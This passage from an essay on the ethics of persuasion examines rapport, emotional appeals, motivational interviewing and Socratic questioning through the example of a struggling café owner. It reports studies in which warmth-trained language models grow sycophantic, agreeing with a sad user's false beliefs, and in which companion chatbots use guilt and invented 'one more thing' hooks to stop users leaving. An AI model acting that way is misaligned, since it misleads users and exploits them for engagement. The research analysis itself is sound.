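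*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a political version in which officials want a law that will increase their power and enrich their patrons. They frighten the public through a compliant media, then present the bill as a security measure. It passes with little opposition because frightened citizens give too much weight to safety. Gorin does not say whether the threat is real. The tactic could work just as well if the threat were real, since it depends on frightening people before they have examined the bill.

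Good warnings often interrupt, so we can't object to someone merely for choosing his moment. If Dana were about to sign, a friend might warn her that she could lose her house, and he would be choosing his moment as carefully as the lender does. But his warning would give her a reason to read the contract, while the lender's gives her a reason to stop reading it. An honest lender might well mention Friday too, but he would add that she has three days to compare rates.

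### Building rapport

A helper can use emotion in four ways. He can build rapport so that Dana feels less threatened, affirm something else she values before giving her bad news, name an emotion she already has, or create a new one to move her.

A helper who only builds rapport affects whether Dana listens but leaves the reasoning to her. By contrast, in another of Gorin's examples, a patient is too depressed to make the choice that fits her own considered judgment. Her doctor gets her to make it by describing the odds in a way that exploits a known bias. Gorin says the framing works as a proxy for the patient's ability to reason.

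Trust also makes people more receptive to bad arguments, so the value of rapport depends on the quality of the information that follows. Training a language model to be warm can make that information worse.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, demonstrated this with five models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models. They had GPT-4o write warmer versions of 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT. The instructions, published in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to express empathy, validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend, while preserving "all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content". The researchers then trained each model further on the warm replies and compared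 it with its original version.

The test questions had clear right answers and covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm models had higher error rates on every task, by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.43 points, which is lower than the "+10 to +30" in the paper's abstract but still large compared with the original error rates.

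The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user deferred to the model or admired it, the gap shrank to 5.24, and anger and happiness made no clear difference. When the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief, both kinds of model made more mistakes, but the increase was larger for the warm ones. If the user was emotional as well as wrong, the warm models' error rate was 12.1 points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 on plain questions. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model expresses sympathy and then agrees.

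Some failures are subtler. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives the example of the myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models will call it a hoax, but a warmer one might instead call coughing "an interesting response". A worried person could easily take that to mean coughing works.

Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on the knowledge test. The warm models hadn't simply become less capable, and a developer who ran only the standard tests would probably have missed the problem.

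The training replies were supposed to contain the same facts as before, yet the models seem to have learned more than a tone of voice. The researchers suggest that people who write warmly also tend to soften hard truths, so a model trained on their writing may connect the two. Another possibility is that the raters in earlier training preferred warm answers to correct ones.

The study used simple training methods and older models, and a company with more elaborate methods might avoid the problem. Three of the models also made more errors when they were only instructed to be warm, though the effect was smaller and less consistent. The researchers think that training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, like a skilled therapist's, could help, but nobody has shown that this works. Dana's question also has no established correct answer, but the researchers found early signs that warm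 models are too ready to affirm users who ask for personal advice, as she is. A model can write the kind reply her friend gave, with a warm opening and the same figures, but developers can't assume that a model they have trained to be kind will include those figures.

### Affirming what else a person values

If Dana doubts the accounts because they threaten her picture of herself, it might help to first strengthen another part of that picture. Psychologists call this self-affirmation. Typically, a person recalls or writes about something they value that is unrelated to the threat. For Dana, it might be her friendships or her children. Praise for her business sense would not work, because that is part of what the accounts call into question.

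The theory is that people resist unwelcome facts partly to protect themselves, so someone who already feels secure can accept them more easily. Steele and Liu's experiments with people who had made themselves look foolish gave the idea early support. Political scientists hoped the theory would apply to partisan beliefs too. In Washington Monthly's *New research on political misperceptions* (2011), Brendan Nyhan described a study with Jason Reifler that tested whether people resist corrections because being corrected threatens their worldview or their idea of who they are.

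The later results are discouraging. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, by Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, brought together work by several teams that had tried self-affirmation on political topics, and it describes the findings as "null results". Nyhan and Reifler are among the paper's twelve authors, so these results don't come from hostile critics failing to reproduce someone else's work.

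Those studies were about party politics, and Dana's case may be different. A voter who feels good about herself is still loyal to her party and has friends who share her views, whereas Dana's belief is mainly about her own venture. That is a reason to test self-affirmation on personal decisions, but not evidence that it works there. An assistant that opened every hard conversation by asking about the user's values would be relying on a method that has failed where researchers had high hopes for it.

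It does have one ethical advantage over praise, because Dana supplies the content herself and the helper has little opportunity to flatter her. If it doesn't work, she has lost a few minutes but hasn't acquired any false beliefs.

### Naming an emotion the person already has

Dana has said that she lies awake over the rent. If her friend answers that this sounds frightening, he adds no new feeling or evidence, but naming the fear lets them ask what exactly she is afraid of and whether it is likely. Suppose she is afraid of losing her house, and they learn that the lease is in the company's name, with no personal guarantee. Much of that fear should then go away, while the fear of losing the café should stay. Counsellors often name feelings this way as part of reflective listening, in which they put into words what a client seems to mean.

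The helper can misjudge what someone feels, and a wrong guess may create the feeling. A tired person who hears that she must feel ashamed may start to wonder whether she should. A model that has read only a few typed messages has little evidence for a guess, so it is safer to ask Dana how she feels about the rent than to tell her. The helper can also be selective. If he names her fear every time it appears and never mentions her pride in the busier mornings, he is doing what the friend did with his one-sided questions.

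In the results on warm models, sadness in the user's message increased errors the most, and sadness also invites a sympathetic reply. A model that acknowledges Dana's distress still has to give her the same figures it would give a cheerful stranger.

### Creating an emotion to move someone

Sometimes a helper has to create an emotion. If Dana doesn't know that she signed a personal guarantee, telling her will frighten her, and it should. That fear comes from a fact she can check, while the line about a good mother gives her nothing to check.

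According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Keith Dowding proposes a stricter standard for democratic debate, under which persuaders should not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. This standard rules out the lender's appeal to fear, because the lender is not afraid for Dana. It is hard to apply to a chatbot, because we don't know what it would mean for a chatbot to share her fear. We can still ask whether the emotion fits her situation, how it affects her attention, and why it comes up at that moment.

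Some companion apps do badly on all of these. The apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extra purchases, so their makers have a reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three datasets. Longer conversations were more likely to include one.

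They then collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a prepared goodbye, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained emotional appeals to keep the user from leaving. The figure was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Most often, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the user was hurting the chatbot by leaving, or hinted at something the user would miss.

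The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies, so a companion app can evidently let people leave without them. The audit does not show whether the other companies wanted these lines. Many of the chatbots play characters, and a model could have learned clinging and jealousy from fiction without anyone intending it. On Pepp's account, the lines could still be manipulative if training had rewarded them for keeping people talking.

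In an experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie, said goodbye, and received one of six scripted replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table gives averages for three of the replies.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Begs the user to stay, because Jessie exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
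| Says there is one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The "one more thing" reply had a very large effect by the standards of psychology (*d* = 1.02 for time and 1.31 for messages, where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations). Begging had smaller effects (0.38 and 0.43). Some of the difference arises because most of us would ask a friend what the one more thing was. But a friend would have something in mind. The researchers wrote Jessie's line in advance and used it whatever the conversation had been about, so when the user became curious, there was not yet anything more to tell.

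The people who stayed were not enjoying themselves more. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the curiosity line did not enjoy the prospect of continuing any more than those who got a plain goodbye, whether they had talked to the chatbot for five minutes or fifteen. In the first experiment, the researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. One participant reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough," after it said that it feared being alone again.

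Guilt did not explain why people stayed, even when the chatbot begged. Their answers suggested that curiosity and anger kept them there, and the angry ones mostly wrote back to object. The researchers had expected guilt to be weak after a single short conversation. Guilt might be stronger in someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year, which the experiment couldn't test.

These replies are manipulative for reasons that don't depend on any one definition of manipulation. The emotion doesn't correspond to anything real, it gives users no information about whether to stay, and the appeal comes just after they have decided to leave. Users can protect themselves somewhat, since De Freitas (2026) reports that curiosity is less likely to keep them in the conversation when they sense a manipulative motive. But the curiosity line is both the most effective reply and the one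 people mind least. In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one reply and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The begging reply scored 70, a neutral goodbye 46, and the curiosity line 43. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would therefore have reason to drop the begging but keep the curiosity line.

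## Motivational interviewing and whether it respects choice

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for changing a behaviour. William Miller, an American psychologist, first described it in 1983 as a way to help problem drinkers, and he later developed it with Stephen Rollnick of Cardiff University. Counsellors now also use it for smoking, diet, medication and many other things. MI sessions are warm and involve little arguing, but the counsellor usually wants a particular outcome and asks questions that lead towards it. Dana's friend did something similar in reply D when he asked only about her doubts, so if that reply was manipulative, MI may be too.

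### How a session works

*Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care* (Black and Forsberg, 2020) describes four overlapping processes in motivational interviewing. In engaging, the counsellor and client build a working relationship. In focusing, they settle on a change to talk about, such as quitting smoking. In evoking, the counsellor draws out the client's own arguments for that change, and in planning, they work out how the client will make the change. The counsellor can return to an earlier process at any point.

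Counsellors use four skills throughout. They ask open questions, which a client can't answer with a yes or a no. They also affirm the client's strengths and efforts, reflect back what the client says, and summarise several remarks together. A simple reflection repeats a remark in other words, while a complex one adds a feeling or a link to something else. If Dana says that the rent is due on Friday, "So you have to pay by the end of the week" is simple, and "You're afraid of letting your staff down" is complex. Resnicow and McMaster (2012), in *Motivational Interviewing*, treat a reflection as a hypothesis. When the counsellor guesses wrong, the client can correct him, and the correction is often useful.

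MI is distinctive in that the counsellor listens for change talk, which is anything a client says in favour of changing, and sustain talk, which is anything in favour of staying the same. *Understanding and Applying Motivational Interviewing for Psychological Problems* (Lundahl and Burke, 2025) lists seven kinds of change talk: desire, ability, reasons, need, commitment, willingness to act, and steps already taken. Counsellors shape their questions, reflections and affirmations so that the client produces more change talk than sustain talk. They neither argue with sustain talk nor encourage it.

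The theory behind this is that people come to believe what they hear themselves argue. According to *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing* (Miller, 2012), people who argue for a position on something that matters to them tend to move towards it if they don't feel pushed. A client who talks about change at gunpoint won't be persuaded by their own words, but one who seems to have come up with the arguments freely probably will be.

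Timing matters too. *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* (Miller and Rollnick, 2009) describes a trial with drug users in which the manual told therapists to end the only session with a plan, whether or not the client was ready. About two-thirds of the clients were ready, and they stayed off drugs almost completely for the next year. The others' commitment dropped back to zero just as the planning began, and they went on using drugs often, though half as often as before. A skilled counsellor would have noticed them backing away and stopped, but these therapists kept planning because the manual told them to.

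### Where the direction enters

Suppose a counsellor thinks Dana should close her café. He asks how it has been going. She says the mornings are getting busier but she lies awake over the rent. "The rent follows you home," he says, and she says she dreads the first of every month. He asks what would be different if she didn't have the café to worry about. She says she would sleep and have her evenings with the children. "It matters to you to be there for them," he says. She agrees, and adds that she can't do another year like this one. "So the rent keeps you awake, you miss your evenings with the children, and you can't face another year of it," he says. "What do you think you might do?" Dana says she could ask the landlord about ending the lease early.

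Everything Dana said was true, and she suggested the last step herself. But her first answer contained a hope and a worry, and the counsellor reflected only the worry. He asked what she would gain by closing but never what she would lose. He affirmed a value that favours closing, and his summary listed three reasons to close and left out the mornings. By the time he asked what she might do, he had made closing the obvious answer.

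Decisional balance is a neutral form of counselling that explores both sides of a choice equally. Miller and Rollnick trace it back to Benjamin Franklin, and they consider it the right method when a counsellor wants to avoid tipping the balance. It begins with the same question, and Dana gives the same answer. This time the counsellor says, "The mornings are picking up, and the rent still keeps you awake." He asks what she would gain by closing, and she mentions sleep and her evenings. Then he asks what she would lose, and follows up that answer just as carefully. His summary includes everything she has said, which he might write down for her like this:

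| | Keep the café | Close the café |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | Busier mornings, regulars she is fond of | Sleep, evenings with the children |
| Against | Losses of $3,000 a month, dread of the rent | Giving up something she built, staff out of work |

When he asks where that leaves her, Dana may still say she should talk to the landlord. She may also ask whether the mornings could ever cover the rent, which nothing in the directed session prompted her to ask.

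A counsellor's choice of question can strongly affect the answer. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analysed 66 sessions in which therapists talked with schizophrenia patients about taking their medication. When a therapist asked about *not* taking it, patients replied with sustain talk (against taking the medication) 58% of the time and change talk (in favour of taking it) 8% of the time. After a question that covered both sides, they replied with sustain talk 19% of the time and change talk 36% of the time, nearly twice as often. Perhaps the patients were already leaning towards taking the medication, or perhaps they knew what the therapist hoped to hear.

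### How well it works, and why

MI has a small benefit on average. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* cites a meta-analysis of 119 studies that found an effect of *d* = 0.22 compared with other interventions. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a random person who received MI would do better than a random person from the comparison group about 56% of the time. Lundahl and Burke describe the benefit as a 10–15% improvement over comparison treatments.

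Results vary widely around the average. *Which interventions for alcohol use should be included*, a review of earlier reviews, covers one on heavy drinkers in which brief MI nearly doubled the odds of drinking moderately 6 to 12 months later, and another on low- and middle-income countries that found almost no effect.

Some of the benefit may come simply from the time and attention clients receive. *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes* combined 97 randomised trials and found that people in programmes with MI walked about 1,300 more steps a day than those in comparison groups. But when the comparison programme was equally intensive, the reviewers found no evidence that MI added anything. They also rated most of the trials as at high risk of bias.

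Change talk explains less of the effect than the theory predicts. Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2017) tested each step in the theory with a meta-analysis of 36 studies and 3,025 participants, presented in the *Proceedings of the 14th annual conference of INEBRIA*. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* summarises the results. Counsellors who followed the method heard more change talk, but also more sustain talk, which the theory doesn't predict. The amount of change talk was unrelated to whether clients changed, though its share of all talk for or against change did predict this. More sustain talk went with slightly worse outcomes. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* likewise cites two meta-analyses in which sustain talk predicted behaviour and change talk did not.

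These correlations have an obvious alternative explanation. Someone who is about to quit drinking has less to say in defence of drinking, so what they say might reflect a decision without causing it. To find out whether the counsellor's direction matters, researchers have to vary it and keep everything else the same.

Two trials compared MI with a non-directional version and reached different results. In New Zealand, Sellman and co-workers gave people with alcohol dependence either MI or counselling that was equally warm but non-directional. Six months later, the MI group had lower rates of heavy drinking, while the other group did no better than people who had received only the usual treatment. *Development and differentiability of three brief interventions for risky alcohol use* reports a trial in which Morgenstern and co-workers compared four sessions of MI with a non-directional version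 and with no treatment, and all three groups ended up about the same. We therefore don't know how much the selective part of MI adds, although it is the part that raises the ethical problem.

### Language models as counsellors

MI takes years to learn well, and even trained counsellors drift away from it, so researchers have been keen to automate it. *New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the studies of AI systems that deliver it. All 15 studies reported that the systems were practical and users accepted them, but only 6 had checked whether the systems were really doing MI, according to *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026).

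Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, tested a chatbot called MIBot on 106 smokers. MIBot was GPT-4o with one long set of instructions that the team's engineers wrote and revised with expert clinicians. Early versions talked too much, made assumptions about how much people smoked and moved to planning too soon. The final version was instructed to begin with small talk and to wait for sustain talk (arguments against quitting) to decline before discussing a plan. A second copy of GPT-4o checked each reply for harmful content, such as a suggestion to smoke.

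The smokers rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that they could quit. The average was 2.8 before the conversation and 4.5 a week later. About 60% became more confident, and 14% became less confident. Their average rating of how important it was to quit rose by 0.5, and their readiness to quit right now hardly changed.

It is hard to know how much of this the chatbot caused, because there was no control group. Ali and colleagues had selected mostly people who started with low confidence, and people who give an unusually low rating one day tend to give a higher one the next time, whatever happens in between. The participants were also paid, and they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Confidence predicts quitting, but people can become more confident without quitting. The team plans a randomised trial.

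To measure how well MIBot followed the method, the researchers again used GPT-4o, which split each transcript into single remarks and labelled them using the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code, a standard scheme for rating sessions. It labelled 98% of the chatbot's remarks as consistent with MI, compared with 92% of the counsellors' remarks in a set of good human demonstrations. Change talk made up 59% of the participants' remarks for or against change, compared with 53% in the demonstrations. Four people labelled ten of the transcripts by hand as a check, and agreement was substantial (about 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Participants gave the chatbot 42 out of 50 for empathy, lower than the average of 46 for nurses in an earlier study.

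Jha and colleagues compared ten models with an addiction psychiatrist at a hospital in Bengaluru. They used 96 written practice conversations and 34 real sessions with 30 patients. At each therapist turn, each model was given the conversation so far and wrote its own reply. Two raters scored the replies on another standard scale, the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI).

All ten models reached at least fair competence on the scale's overall ratings. The researchers tested the best three, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 and xAI's Grok 3, on the real sessions. About 96% of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's. The models offered more than 2.8 reflections per question, while the psychiatrist offered 1.2. Gemini ranked first on 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist on 7. Two other psychiatrists tried to tell the models' replies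 from human ones in the practice conversations and were right 56% of the time. They knew that two-thirds of the therapists were AI, so they would have scored 67% by answering "AI" every time.

This comparison is less favourable to the models than it looks. The psychiatrist spoke to patients in real time and typically said 7 words at a turn, while the models typically wrote between 27 and 46. One of the two raters had also written the human replies in the practice conversations, so she may have recognised her own work. Most importantly, the patients' words were fixed replies to the psychiatrist, so nobody found out how the patients would have answered the models.

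Both studies show that language models from 2024 and 2025 could produce good written MI. Neither shows that this helps people change, or that the models avoid steering people when they shouldn't. The scoring wouldn't reveal inappropriate steering, because it counts change talk as a success. A model that skilfully drew Dana towards the wrong decision could get an excellent score, while one that gave both sides equal attention would probably lose marks. Developers would need to account for this if they used these scales to train a model.

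### The dispute about manipulation

Miller (1994), in *Motivational Interviewing*, describes MI as a middle way between passivity and coercion, and says that people who call it manipulative are combining a description with a judgment. He discusses three things the description could mean: that MI changes behaviour, that it does so in people who never asked to change, or that it may work in ways they don't immediately notice.

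Any treatment that works changes behaviour, so changing behaviour can't be the objection. The other two objections are more serious in Dana's case. She asked for confirmation, not help with a decision, and she might not notice that the counsellor had passed over the mornings. Withers (1995), replying in an article also called *Motivational interviewing*, asks whether MI raises problems that other therapies don't, and suggests separating the goals of therapy from its means. That distinction is useful because the best-known defence of MI is about its means, while many of the troubling cases are about its goals.

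Miller and Rollnick defend MI on the grounds that it can only bring out motives a person already has, and that a counsellor can't use it to trick people into doing what they don't want to do. They later wrote that it has no basis for working unless the change fits the client's own goals or values. In *Understanding Motivational Interviewing*, where they answer practitioners' questions, Miller sees no conflict between eliciting change talk and respecting autonomy, because the motives and ideas are the client's own. Rollnick is less sure, and says the tension between promoting a client's well-being and supporting their autonomy "is for real."

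Black and Forsberg doubt that MI works only on people's deeper values. They argue that reinforcing *any* remark in favour of a change may influence someone, even a remark that expresses a passing mood. The counsellor may keep the client from thinking the decision through by drawing attention away from good reasons against the change. Black and Helgason (2018), in *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care*, consider the reply that MI often fails even when skilled counsellors use it, as we'd expect if it depended on motives people already had. But they point out that some clients' resistance doesn't show that nobody was manipulated. To find out, a researcher would need to know what the clients valued before the session.

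A simpler problem with the defence is that people have conflicting values. Dana wants to be with her children, which favours closing the café, but she also wants to run something of her own. The lender could use MI to sell her the second loan by asking what she is proudest of, what it would mean to her to see the place full, and what she could do with another six months. Her answers would be sincere, and the loan would fit her values. If a counsellor could lead her to either decision by drawing on things she cares about, the fact that a decision fits her values doesn't show that she has weighed them.

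Some MI techniques also look more like tricks than the official description suggests. Resnicow and McMaster describe the "amplified negative reflection", in which the counsellor exaggerates the client's case against changing. He might tell Dana, "So you see no benefit at all in closing," without believing it, in the hope that she will contradict him. Resnicow and McMaster warn that this can backfire, especially if he sounds sarcastic. They also describe "rolling with resistance", which means "essentially agreeing with the client, even if the statement is factually incorrect". A human counsellor might do this briefly to avoid a quarrel, but a language model that did it would be sycophantic, because it would be telling users that their mistakes were right.

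Morgenstern's trial suggests that selective evoking has no effect on what people do. If that is right, the worry about manipulation mostly goes away, but so does the reason to prefer selective evoking to a balanced conversation. If it does change what people do, it may work partly by leading them to neglect reasons they would have taken seriously.

### The bookmaker and the oncologist

Miller and Rollnick have always objected to using motivational interviewing (MI) for some goals. They say it would be unethical to use it to sell products, fill beds in private clinics or persuade people to take part in research. When a diamond company advertised for a motivational interviewer, they wrote in *Non-Ethical Practice of MI* that practitioners must never use MI to get people to do something that benefits the provider. Miller also doesn't use the evoking side of MI on his children or his wife, because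 he is "not sufficiently detached from their outcomes".

Black and Forsberg ask whether motivational interviewing's own principles are enough to rule out bad goals. The two that seem most likely to help are respect for autonomy, which leaves the decision to the client, and compassion, which commits the counsellor to the client's welfare.

The first example is an imaginary bookmaker who uses motivational interviewing on a customer who loves risk. He encourages bets that could win enormous sums but will probably lose the customer a lot of money. The customer does want the thrill, so the bookmaker can say that he is respecting the customer's autonomy and that the bets fit the customer's values. Miller and Rollnick have a good explanation of why this is still wrong. The bookmaker is acting for his own profit, which violates their principle of compassion.

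Compassion is less help with the oncologist, who sincerely believes that another round of chemotherapy would be best for a patient and uses MI to steer the patient towards it. There are strong reasons against the treatment, including some that matter to the patient. A rule against self-interest doesn't stop the doctor, because she means well and has nothing to gain. Miller and Rollnick could reply that a patient who really didn't want more chemotherapy would have no change talk to offer. But almost anyone with cancer has some reason to want more treatment, such as a wish to see a grandchild born, and a skilled interviewer could find it within minutes.

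In another version of the case, the oncologist is right about the treatment, but the patient has autonomously decided to refuse it. Steering the patient towards treatment seems compassionate but also seems incompatible with respecting their autonomy. Black and Forsberg point out that MI has no rule for deciding whether compassion or autonomy should take priority.

Being open about the preferred outcome would help in some of these cases. Resnicow and McMaster report that some practitioners tell clients which outcome they favour and stress that the decision is the client's own. If the oncologist did this, the patient could ask for the reasons against treatment and take the doctor's preference into account. Openness would do little for the bookmaker's customer, who presumably already knows that bookmakers want people to bet. In Withers's terms, openness can correct a fault in the means but can't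 make a bad goal acceptable.

Black and Forsberg conclude that we have to look beyond the method to the likely benefit, the risk to the client's autonomy and the setting. This is sensible but vague, and their examples from HIV care are more informative. They think a counsellor may always steer a client towards telling sexual partners about a risk of infection, because it is hard to see how knowingly exposing someone could be justified. They generally recommend decisional balance when the client is deciding whether to tell family members who are not at risk, because the family might offer support but might also respond with rejection or violence, and the client would have to live with the result.

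They also argue that motivational interviewing should be compared with what would happen without it. If a doctor would otherwise lecture her patients, a gently one-sided conversation may well be an improvement.

### When to stay neutral

Practitioners call deliberate neutrality equipoise. A counsellor in equipoise may have an opinion but avoids acting on it. Miller (2012) thinks equipoise is appropriate when a couple is deciding whether to have children. He would steer a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine, a drunk driver, a soldier who plays Russian roulette, and a sex offender who is thinking about new victims. He is less certain about a teenager deciding whether to use condoms, but leans towards steering.

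Miller also describes a test from the psychologist Terri Moyers. The test is whether a waitress who works ten hours a day on her feet, and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, would be content for the counsellor to have no opinion. She probably would not be content in the drunk driver's case, but she might well be in the couple's.

Neutrality can be right even when the stakes are very high. Miller says he would ordinarily be neutral about whether someone should leave a violent relationship, although safety comes first and the urge to shout "Get out!!" is strong. Black and Helgason give the example of a dying patient who has to choose between being comfortable but sedated and lucid but in more pain. The better choice depends on what the patient wants, so a counsellor who steered the patient would replace that preference with a guess.

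By this standard, an assistant talking to Dana should be neutral about whether she closes the café, since only she can say what more time would be worth to her. But it shouldn't be neutral about the figures, and a balanced list that left out the monthly losses would mislead her. Rollnick recommends asking permission before giving advice, which would work here too. The assistant could offer to go through the accounts with Dana and then leave the decision to her.

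It is hard for a counsellor to stay neutral. Carl Rogers, the psychologist whose client-centred counselling gave rise to MI, believed that a counsellor shouldn't steer at all. But when his student Charles Truax analysed transcripts of his sessions, he found that Rogers had, without realising it, responded more favourably to some kinds of remark than to others. Black and Helgason compare neutral counselling to walking a tightrope, and directed counselling to crossing a stream on stepping stones, where a slip only gets your feet wet. They argue that a counsellor who can't stay neutral may do better to steer openly, with the client's consent, than to promise neutrality and fail.

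A language model can easily ask one question about each side, but it could still bias the conversation through what it reflects and summarises. Neither Ali's team nor Jha's tested whether a model could stay neutral.

Staying neutral also has drawbacks when one answer is better. In a trial with 509 heavy drinkers, Carey and co-workers found that MI reduced drinking, but that MI with an added decisional balance did no better than the control groups. The exercise had apparently reminded people of what they liked about alcohol. That is a good reason not to use it with someone who drives drunk, but it is no objection to using it with Dana, because nobody knows that closing is the right answer.

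In four experiments, Nenkov and Gollwitzer asked people to consider the good and bad consequences of pursuing a goal. People who were still deciding became less committed to the goal, but people who had already decided became more committed, apparently because they defended their choice. If Dana has already decided to keep the café and only wants reassurance, even a balanced conversation could strengthen her belief without giving her any new reason for it. An assistant could ask her early on whether she is still deciding, and what the accounts would have to show for her to change her mind.

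## Cognitive therapy and how to question a belief without dictating the answer

Asking Dana what the accounts would have to show treats her belief about the café as something she can check. Cognitive therapists do the same with beliefs that make people miserable. The American psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed cognitive therapy in the 1960s, at first for depression, and it is now part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). It is closer to Dana's problem than motivational interviewing is, because a cognitive therapist asks whether what the client thinks is true, while a motivational interviewer listens for change talk, which is about what the client might do.

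### Testing a thought

The therapist and client start by identifying a specific thought. Padesky (2019), in *Action, Dialogue & Discovery*, gives the example of a client who says, "I looked so weird at the party." They list the evidence for and against this, such as who was there and what anybody said. They form an alternative that fits all the evidence, perhaps that the client felt nervous but looked much like everyone else. Finally, they test the thought with a behavioural experiment. The client might act out the conversation on video and compare the recording with how they imagined they looked.

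Dana thinks the café will turn around. The busier mornings are evidence for this, and the monthly loss of $3,000 is evidence against it. Another possibility is that the café could survive only if the mornings keep getting busier. If she opens 25 days a month, she needs another $120 a day to break even. That means 30 more customers a day, if each leaves her $4 after the cost of their food and drink. She could test this by counting her customers for four weeks, but she should first write down what count would make her reconsider, or she may decide afterwards that any result was encouraging. The four weeks would also cost her nearly $3,000, so she might prefer to start with her old till records.

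Therapists call this way of working collaborative empiricism, because therapist and client investigate the belief together and use evidence to judge it. *Socratic Dialogue Rating Scale & Coding Manual* (Padesky, 2020) describes how an observer can recognise and rate it. Collaborative therapists ask questions out of real curiosity, wait for the answers and change course when the client objects. Empirical therapists follow the data instead of aiming for "a predetermined endpoint", and they are as curious about facts that don't fit their theory as about facts that do. This guards against the therapist's mistakes as well as the client's, since a therapist who knows a lot about depression may know very little about the client's job.

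### Changing minds or guiding discovery

Socratic questioning means asking questions that lead a person to examine the evidence for a belief. In the early 1990s many cognitive therapists taught it as a way to change clients' minds. Christine Padesky, an American psychologist, argued in a 1993 talk in London that it should guide discovery. She warned against questions that imply "there is one truth the client is missing" (quoted in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *Staff Perspective*).

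Her example was Stuart, a depressed man who called himself a complete failure in every way. One therapist tried to change his mind by reminding him of his successes. Another helped him work out that he wanted to talk to his children more, laugh more and encourage them. The contrast is a little unfair, because the better therapist never tested whether Stuart was a failure. That may not matter for Stuart, but Dana needs to know whether the café can cover its costs.

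An assistant that wanted to change Dana's mind might ask how many months the café has made a profit. She says none. It asks what she would tell a friend in the same position. She says she would probably tell the friend to stop, but the mornings are getting busier. It asks whether there is any other sign of improvement, and she can't think of one. Then it asks, "So would it be fair to say that you've been running on hope?"

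To guide discovery, the assistant could ask Dana what she has seen that makes her expect a recovery. She mentions the mornings, and the assistant asks how much busier they are. She says she gets about 15 more customers a day than six months ago. It asks what worries her, and she brings up the rent and the losses. It lists all of this in her own words and asks, "What do you make of it?" Dana works out that she still needs another 30 customers a day. At the same pace, that will take a year and cost her about $18,000, since the losses should shrink as the customers come. She may decide that a year is worth it or far too long, but either way she has learned something the assistant didn't know when it started asking.

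This conversation follows the four stages of Padesky's model: questions that gather information, empathic listening, a summary, and questions that ask the client to put it all together. Padesky wants therapists to repeat a client's exact words, because a paraphrase makes clients stop and compare it with their own words, whereas motivational interviewers value nearly the opposite. The language models in Jha's study almost always added a feeling or a link in their reflections, so they would probably lose marks on Padesky's scale.

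Some kinds of wording show that the questioner has already decided.

| Wording | What gives it away | More open wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Isn't it time to face the figures?" | It assumes she is avoiding them | "What do you make of the figures?" |
| "Has it ever made a profit?", from someone who has read the accounts | The questioner knows the answer | "The accounts show no profit so far. Does that match what you expected?" |
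| "Apart from the mornings, is there any sign of improvement?" | It sets aside her best evidence without examining it | "How much busier are the mornings?" |
| "So you've been running on hope?" | It draws the conclusion for her | "How does this fit with what you thought at the start?" |

According to Padesky's manual, clients rarely say "Yes, but…" about their own discoveries. They usually say it when the therapist has just given advice or drawn the conclusion for them. Dana's remark about the mornings was this kind of objection, and the assistant that was trying to change her mind dismissed it.

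But a biased questioner can avoid all of this wording, like the friend who asked only about Dana's doubts. Checking whether any of her answers changed his next question reveals more.

### Questions with a known answer

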